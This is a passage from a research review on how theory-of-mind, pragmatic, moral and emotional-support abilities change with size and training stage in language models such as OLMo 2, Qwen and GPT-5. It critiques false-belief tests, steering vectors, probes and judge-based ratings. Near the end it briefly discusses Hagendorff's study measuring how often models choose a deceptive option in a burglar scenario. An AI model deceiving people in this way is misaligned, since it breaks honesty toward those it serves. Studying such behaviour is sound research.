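Rivière and colleagues also asked about plain facts by giving each passage four new last sentences, for 768 items in total. The questions were where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on both locations and on who moved the object generally rose earlier than false-belief accuracy and ended higher.

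We would expect this order if reasoning about beliefs builds on following the story. But the order fits equally well with the simpler explanation that false-belief scores rise because the model follows stories better.

The model did badly on the remaining question, which asked who had put the object in its first location. Throughout pretraining, it tended to name the character who moved the object later. The researchers suspected that the wording caused this, because their questions used "put" for one character and "moved" for the other. At the final checkpoint, they repeated the test with "put" for both characters ("The person who put the book in the" followed by one location or the other) and found the same bias.

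In a second test, the researchers kept all 192 passages but ended each with a sentence about the character who had moved the object, as in "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the correct answer is always its real location. The 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the old location when the sentence used "thinks". The only other tested model to make this error was the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Ullman had found the same mistake in an early OpenAI model.

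The model's answers about Marta also depended on what David knew. If David was away when Marta moved the wine, the model put more probability on the old location. Rivière and colleagues estimate that David's absence shifted the odds by a factor of about 2.5, and the word "thinks" shifted them by a factor of about 9. The model seems to have registered that somebody was mistaken without reliably tracking who. Responding differently to false-belief and true-belief stories is therefore not enough to show that it represents what each character knows.

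### What post-training changes

Post-training could help, because it rewards models for working out what a user means. Earlier research had suggested that this resembles the pressure to cooperate that shapes human communication. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea on their 17 models and found that post-trained versions did better overall. The gap between the two cues on false-belief stories was also smaller in versions trained to follow instructions.

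The gap was larger in versions trained to reason. The reported effects suggest that the regression's baseline is base models on explicit false-belief stories. If so, reasoning versions had about twice the odds of base models of answering those stories correctly, but only about 0.7 times the odds on implicit false-belief stories and 0.8 times on explicit true-belief stories. The apparent improvement would then be concentrated in stories where the word "thinks" already points to the right answer.

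These estimates are uncertain because the reasoning versions came only from OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The test also compares probabilities at the end of the passage, so a reasoning model cannot reason before it answers. The result describes how reasoning training changes a model's immediate predictions, and it may not hold for answers the model gives after reasoning.

OLMo 2 shows the effect of each stage separately.

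| Stage | Kouwenhoven and colleagues | Rivière and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | No clear difference between start and end | Explicit scores of the 13B model stayed stable |
| Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning | False-belief scores rose somewhat in smaller models and least in the 32B model | Implicit false-belief scores of the 13B model improved markedly |
| Post-training as a whole | True-belief scores changed little, but fell in the 32B model and, with the implicit cue, in the 1B model | Explicit scores of the 13B model stayed stable |

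Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model's implicit false-belief accuracy improved while its true-belief accuracy changed little. A stronger preference for the start location would have lowered true-belief accuracy, so this is some of the better evidence for a real gain in sensitivity. In the 32-billion-parameter model, where false-belief accuracy was already high, post-training mainly increased errors on the controls. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that a model this large has learned the standard plot well enough to give the usual answer by default.

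A graph of finished chat models would mix the effects of post-training with the effect of size. Post-training raises scores on false-belief stories more for smaller models than for larger ones, so size appears to matter less on those stories than it did at the end of pretraining.

### A link with "thinks", or an ability it hides

The results with "thinks" have two possible explanations. Models may have learned from ordinary text that "X thinks" tends to introduce a mistaken belief, and their false-belief scores may largely reflect that habit. Or larger models may be sensitive to what characters know, but the habit hides it on some items. The habit probably comes from what linguists call an anti-presupposition, in which saying that John thinks something weakly implies that it isn't so. Trott and colleagues found that people show the habit about as strongly as the typical model, so the habit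 alone is no sign that a reader lacks theory of mind.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the verb causes the shift by intervening in the post-trained OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters:

1. They ran pairs of passages that differed only in the cue and recorded the model's internal state at the last word.
2. They subtracted the state for the implicit cue from the state for the explicit one. The result, which they call a think vector, represents what changes inside the model when the sentence names the belief.
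3. While the model processed another passage, they added this vector to its internal state or subtracted it. They always built the vector from the 11 other scenarios, so it couldn't carry information about the story in question.

Adding the vector to passages without "thinks" raised false-belief accuracy and lowered true-belief accuracy. Subtracting it from passages with "thinks" did the reverse. Both changes shifted the answers as if the researchers had swapped one cue for the other. Unexpectedly, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy. The researchers think doubling the signal disrupted the model.

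The experiment is good evidence that something in the explicit sentence pushes the model towards the start location. It is less certain that the cause is the meaning of "thinks", because the two endings also differ in other words. One ends with "in the" and the other with "from the", and the story usually opens with the character putting the object "in the" start location. Repetition of that phrase is probably not the main cause, at least in the 13-billion-parameter model, because that model did well on questions about the object's final location, which also end with "in the". Replacing "thinks" with "knows" would be a cleaner comparison, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend trying other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

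A habit of favouring the start location after "thinks" can't explain all of the results, because it would apply equally to false-belief and true-belief stories and have no effect on sentences without the verb. The two largest OLMo 2 models distinguish the stories best when the verb is absent, with scores of 0.44 and 0.58. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference in log odds is about the same with the implicit cue (2.6) as with the explicit one (2.9). This would be expected if the verb shifted the model's general preference without changing its sensitivity to the difference between the stories.

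The second reading therefore describes the largest models better, as long as "sensitivity" means only that they respond to the events of the story. The errors about Marta are a reason not to claim more. A tester could measure how much David's absence changes answers about David, then subtract how much it changes answers about Marta. Only the difference would be evidence that the model tracks David's knowledge in particular.

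Psychologists have a similar dispute about children. According to *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (2025), children who begin to pass false-belief tasks at about 4 also begin to fail true-belief controls, and they recover only at about 8 to 10. In these controls, a character watches an object being moved, but the children predict that the character will look in the first location. One explanation is that they use a simple rule that happens to give the right answer in false-belief stories. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True…* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) examines another possible explanation, that children look for a hidden mistake when asked about a character who saw everything, because people seldom discuss somebody's view of a situation unless that person might be wrong.

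The evidence from children is mixed. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) reports that the difficulty disappeared in some studies when researchers made the question less odd or used no language. Other studies found the difficulty under conditions that the rival account predicts, such as when the character leaves the scene and the experimenter doesn't draw attention to the departure.

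The parallel with models is imperfect, because the children make their mistake when predicting an action, and OLMo 2 13B gets 90% of the true-belief items that ask for an action right. But the research on children suggests a useful control, which is to add true-belief stories in which David stays in the room. The character leaves at some point in all 192 passages, even in the true-belief stories, so the new versions would show whether his departure, as well as the verb, leads models to expect a mistake.

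## What tests of pragmatic, moral and emotional abilities show

Taking a hint, judging right and wrong and comforting a friend all depend partly on understanding what other people think and feel, so one might expect these abilities to develop alongside false-belief reasoning. It is hard to tell whether they do, because researchers measure them in very different ways. Some ask a judge which of two answers is better, some train classifiers on a model's internal states, and some rate whole conversations.

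### Implied meaning

Pragmatics is the study of how people mean more than they literally say. If someone asks "Did you finish the report?" and hears "I had a really busy weekend", they will probably take it as a no. Linguists call this implied meaning an implicature.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested how well 22 models explain why a speaker chooses one wording over another. In one item, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" The two possible replies are a plain yes with a reason and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations, and the researchers kept the 650 that all three annotators approved. They used each item twice, once for each reply. GPT-4.1 compared the models' explanations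 with the reference, either by rating them from 1 to 10 or by picking the better of two.

The table shows how often the later training stage won. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token.

| Model | SFT against base | Preference tuning against SFT | Preference tuning against base | Expected from the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 89% | 92% |
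| OLMo 2 13B | 72% | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43% | 92% | 86% | 90% |
| OLMoE | 68% | 55% | 80% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% | 94% |

The last column assumes that each model has a single strength, which means the odds of winning can be multiplied. For OLMo 2 7B, multiplying odds of 2.7 and 4.1 gives about 11 to 1, or a 92% chance of winning. The assumption holds roughly, but the result for OLMoE is off by 8 points, so small differences on such a scale mean little.

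The one reported win rate between two model sizes is for Llama 70B, which beat Llama 8B 66% of the time. That is odds of about 2 to 1 for a model with almost nine times as many parameters. Post-training made a bigger difference. The preference-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat its own base version with odds of about 5 to 1.

A single win rate can't show whether the improvement was sudden, because steady gains can also produce a high one. If each model in a family beats the next smaller one, half its size, 60% of the time, then after six such equal steps the largest model would beat the smallest 92% of the time. To find a jump, a tester would have to compare neighbouring sizes at the same training stage and look for one win rate far above the others. Even that could show only a sharp improvement, not whether the smaller model lacked the ability entirely, because win rates have no zero point.

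The ratings from 1 to 10 don't provide a clear zero point either. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence of real pragmatic competence. But the scale is generous. In one of their examples, Callie arrives two hours late for dinner, the host makes a sarcastic remark, and she jokes about being "fashionably late". OLMo 2 7B explained her joke as an expression of gratitude, and the judge still gave it 5 points for noticing the humour. The averages also exclude incoherent answers. If small models gave more of these, their averages are too high, and the effect of size is larger than it looks.

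Scores from the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample of 150 explanations, with rank correlations between 0.65 and 0.85. This makes the direction of the large differences credible, but part of what preference tuning taught the models may be a style of explanation that GPT-4.1 scores highly.

Yu and colleagues also repeated an older test in which the model decides whether an indirect answer means yes or no. Guessing gives 50%.

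| Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (result from 2023) | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 70.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 75.5% |

In the older study, Laura Ruis and colleagues concluded that only models tuned on example instructions did clearly better than chance. Two years later, a base model with about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters scored higher than GPT-3, so any minimum size proposed earlier for understanding implicature would have been wrong. Gains within each newer family are modest, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scores slightly below the smaller one, so accuracy does not appear to jump with size. However, the evidence consists only of accuracies at three sizes per family.

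Yu and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text matters as well as model size, because Qwen3 1.7B, which was trained on about nine times as much text as OLMo 2 7B, got a higher average rating (6.48 against 6.13). This is plausible, but the two families also differ in design and in the quality of their training text.

### Whether pragmatics and mental-state reasoning share parts

If pragmatic and mental-state reasoning use the same parts of a network, they should improve together. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested this on 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 22 sets of questions about mental states and 16 about pragmatics. They computed the average log probability per token of each answer option but reported only accuracy, which turned a continuous score into a threshold score.

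Models that did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68), and larger models did better on both. The researchers sorted the models into three size groups, with limits at 8, 32 and 72 billion parameters. These groups are enough to show that scores improve with size, but they are far too coarse to show where any sudden jump occurs.

The correlation could simply mean that better models are better at everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this and found that a model's accuracy on mental states predicted its pragmatic accuracy better than its accuracy on grammar and simple inferences between sentences did. This only partly rules out the simpler explanation, because language models learn basic grammar very early in training. Grammar scores may therefore differ too little between finished models to predict anything.

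The researchers then looked for shared parts inside 20 of the models:

1. They gave each model stories that require reasoning about mental states and control stories that don't. In one story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running. In a control, a printed bus schedule is out of date because the departure time has changed.
2. They selected the units in the network whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units.
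3. They set those units to zero and repeated the tests.
4. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units that responded almost identically to both kinds of story.

Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy on both mental states and pragmatics more than switching off the comparison units did, but the difference was small, probably between one and two percentage points. The researchers could not clearly show that accuracy fell more on pragmatics than on grammar and sentence inference. Accuracy also fell on a task that only requires keeping track of objects, so what mental-state and pragmatic tasks share may have more to do with following a story than with understanding other minds. Switching off units selected with stories about communication, which should matter most for pragmatics, didn't have the predicted effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues reasonably call their evidence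 suggestive.

They found no clear difference between model sizes in how much the damage mattered. But they chose models that generally did better than chance, and tested each one only on question sets where it did so. Because these models already had some of the ability, the result can't show whether the shared part appears when the ability does.

### What a probe measures

Research on moral abilities has gone further back in training, using probes. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a language model's internal states. The researcher runs the model on a sentence, records the numbers that one layer produces and averages them over the tokens. The probe then computes

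P(moral) = logistic(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of averaged numbers, *w* is a list of weights, one for each number, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe separates moral sentences from neutral ones, and the researcher tests it on new sentences.

High probe accuracy means that the network's activations differ between the two kinds of sentence, but the model may not use that difference when it writes. The probe learns the distinction from labels that the researcher supplies, so it can succeed long before the model can answer a moral question, or even if the model never learns to answer one.

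### Moral words and moral meaning in early training

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo 2 1B, which cover about 76 billion tokens, or 2% of the model's pretraining. The probes used pairs of sentences that differed in only a word or two. Reblitz-Richardson counted an ability as present once the probes' accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%.

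| Type of pair | Example of the difference | Accuracy from the words alone | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral, meaning from context | lying to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

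The middle column shows how well a classifier does when it sees only which words occur, without using the language model. The dates follow exactly the same order as the scores in that column, so they may reflect only that some pairs are easier to tell apart by their vocabulary, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

A second test gives better evidence that the model represents moral meaning built from several words. The context pairs come in four types, based on what makes the act wrong, such as the motive or the person affected. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, whose contrasting words are almost entirely different. At the end of pretraining, these probes were right 85% of the time, while a classifier given only the words was right 60% of the time.

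Accuracy on this second test rose from 55% before training to 67% at step 2,000, passed 70% by step 3,000, reached 78% at step 5,000 and levelled off near 82% around step 9,000. The same ability therefore appears at step 5,000 on the first test but at step 3,000 on the second. On the first test, that step also ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the sentences were randomly divided into training and test sets. All these figures come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the step would vary between runs.

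The probes for single words rose fastest. Reblitz-Richardson describes them as going from chance to their plateau within one interval of 1,000 steps, but does not claim a true discontinuity. The published figures for the moral probe show a slower rise, from 59% before training to about 75% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000. The first two checkpoints are also about 2 billion training tokens apart.

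Five thousand steps are about 10 billion tokens, while OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion before its false-belief scores rose above chance. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from a probe and the second from the model's own answers. If it had to answer moral questions itself, the 1-billion-parameter model might do no better than it did on false beliefs.

Because probe accuracy levels off so early, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise it takes to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. The amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, mostly because the scale of the model's internal numbers changed. After adjusting for their typical size in each layer, the two values were 13.8 and 15.0. As with log odds, researchers need to check whether scale explains a change in an internal measure before interpreting it.

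### A pattern caused by the seed

The probe itself can also create a pattern. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty, on the same 37 checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how similar the six sets of weights were using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

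With the same probe seed for every checkpoint, the average similarity rose smoothly from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then drifted down to 0.29. A first analysis had run in several batches without a fixed seed. Its values seemed to fall into two clusters, near 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. These clusters, which could have been read as the model switching between two ways of organizing morality, disappeared when every checkpoint got the same seed.

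The seed matters because each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences. Many different parameter settings separate so few sentences equally well, and the random starting point influences which one the probe learns. This also explains why the accuracy curve looked the same in both analyses and did not reveal the seed's effect. Fixing the seed makes checkpoints comparable, but averaging over several seeds would be safer, because a single seed could still bias the result.

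To connect a model's internal states with its behaviour, researchers have to change the states and see how its answers change. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found a direction in the internal states for each of five moral concerns. Adding a direction while a model was working on an answer shifted its moral judgments in predictable ways. They conclude that the moral structure emerges in pretraining, because base models already have it. But they tested only finished models, so they couldn't determine when the structure appeared or how suddenly.

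### A registered prediction about advice

A grieving person may want to be heard rather than given advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* reports a test of whether models hold back advice in such conversations. Each model talked for three turns with a simulated user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the conversation from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including advice restraint.

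The researchers wrote down ten predictions before they scored the data. One was that advice restraint would emerge at the middle tier of each model family. They measured the change with Cliff's delta, which compares every score of the larger model with every score of the smaller one:

delta = share of pairs in which the larger model scores higher − share in which it scores lower

Delta is 0 if the two models do equally well and 1 if the larger model's worst score beats the smaller model's best. Without ties, a delta of 0.5 means the larger model scores higher in 75% of the pairs. The prediction required a delta of at least 0.55, or 0.50 under a more lenient rule.

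| Family | Step | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mini to standard | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 to 27 billion parameters | 0.21 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku to Sonnet | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite to Flash | 0.11 |

The prediction failed in all four families. With 30 conversations per model, delta has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the failure is clear for GPT-5.4 and Gemini but not for Claude. The paper calls all four families closed, although Qwen3.5's parameters are public.

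A successful result would not have shown a jump either. If scores are normally distributed and the average rises by one standard deviation at every tier, delta is about 0.52 at every step, so steady growth meets the lenient rule. Delta also doesn't measure how large the difference is. If one model always scores 8.0 and the next always scores 8.1, delta is 1.

After the prediction failed, the researchers looked at the other qualities and found larger steps in emotional calibration, which means matching the intensity and tone of the user's feelings. The largest difference between neighbouring tiers was 0.91 for both Qwen3.5 and Gemini, 0.61 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT-5.4. The researchers count these steps as evidence of emergence, although they had predicted gradual growth for this quality. But they chose the quality and the steps after seeing the results, and they label the analysis exploratory.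 Elsewhere, the paper illustrates the finding with differences of only 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude, apparently from different steps.

A fault in the Qwen3.5 conversations may also explain part of the rise in that family. The models leaked their private reasoning into the reply to the user in 72% of cases with 4 billion parameters, 43% with 9 billion and 28% with 27 billion. A user in distress who receives a page of working notes is unlikely to feel understood, so the ratings could improve with size simply because the leaks became rarer.

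The researchers ran two further checks that add little evidence about emergence. They took logarithms of the ratings to see whether the scoring scale had created the trends, and the trends kept their direction. But a logarithm can't recover information that the judge lost by giving whole-number ratings. They also ran a breakpoint-detection program on 63 curves, and it reported 42 cases of emergence. A rate that high suggests the program counts ordinary improvement as a jump.

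Their registration deserves some credit because they reported that six of the ten predictions failed. But it was only internal, so outsiders can't verify the dates.

### When a low score is not a missing ability

GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, on advice restraint, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.3. A plot of the average would have hidden this drop, but anyone who saw only the advice restraint scores might have concluded that GPT-5 lacked an ability GPT-4.1 had.

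The researchers then told GPT-5 to listen and not to advise unless asked. Its score rose from 5.9 to 9.3, above GPT-4.1's usual 8.3. Two judges from other companies saw smaller but clear gains of about 1.5 to 1.7 points. GPT-5 could therefore hold back advice, but didn't do so by default. A tester should try asking a small model directly for a social ability before claiming that the model lacks it.

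Comparisons between different models also misled the researchers about reasoning. Models trained to reason scored about 2 points lower on advice restraint than comparable chat models, and an earlier version of the paper attributed the difference to reasoning. When the researchers switched reasoning on and off within each of 11 models, none did significantly worse with reasoning on, and three improved.

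*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* concludes that a model's generation matters for emotional support and its size does not. There is good evidence that generation matters, but the claim about size is too strong. Among 15 Qwen models, the quality of support had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the number of parameters, compared with 0.80 with generation. The ratings are also uncertain. On real support conversations, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and the agreement was 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

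### Abilities that rest on threshold scores alone

The evidence on implicature across model sizes and the correlation between pragmatics and mental-state reasoning are both based only on accuracies. Hagendorff likewise measured deception by counting how often each model chose the deceptive option. The dates when moral meaning emerges depend on two thresholds, because each probe's answer is scored as right or wrong and the ability counts as present at 70%.

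Deception would be the easiest of these abilities to retest with a continuous score. In Hagendorff's burglar story, the model chooses between two rooms, so a tester could record the log odds between them in open models. The tester would also need a matched control in which the person asking is the owner's friend and there is no reason to lie. The difference in log odds between the two versions would measure how strongly the model's answer depends on who is asking, even in small models that name the same room both times.

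Truong and colleagues measured everyday social reasoning on a continuous scale by estimating models' abilities from probabilities on SocialIQA. These abilities grew steadily. This is evidence against a sudden jump, but only for models with up to 1 billion parameters.
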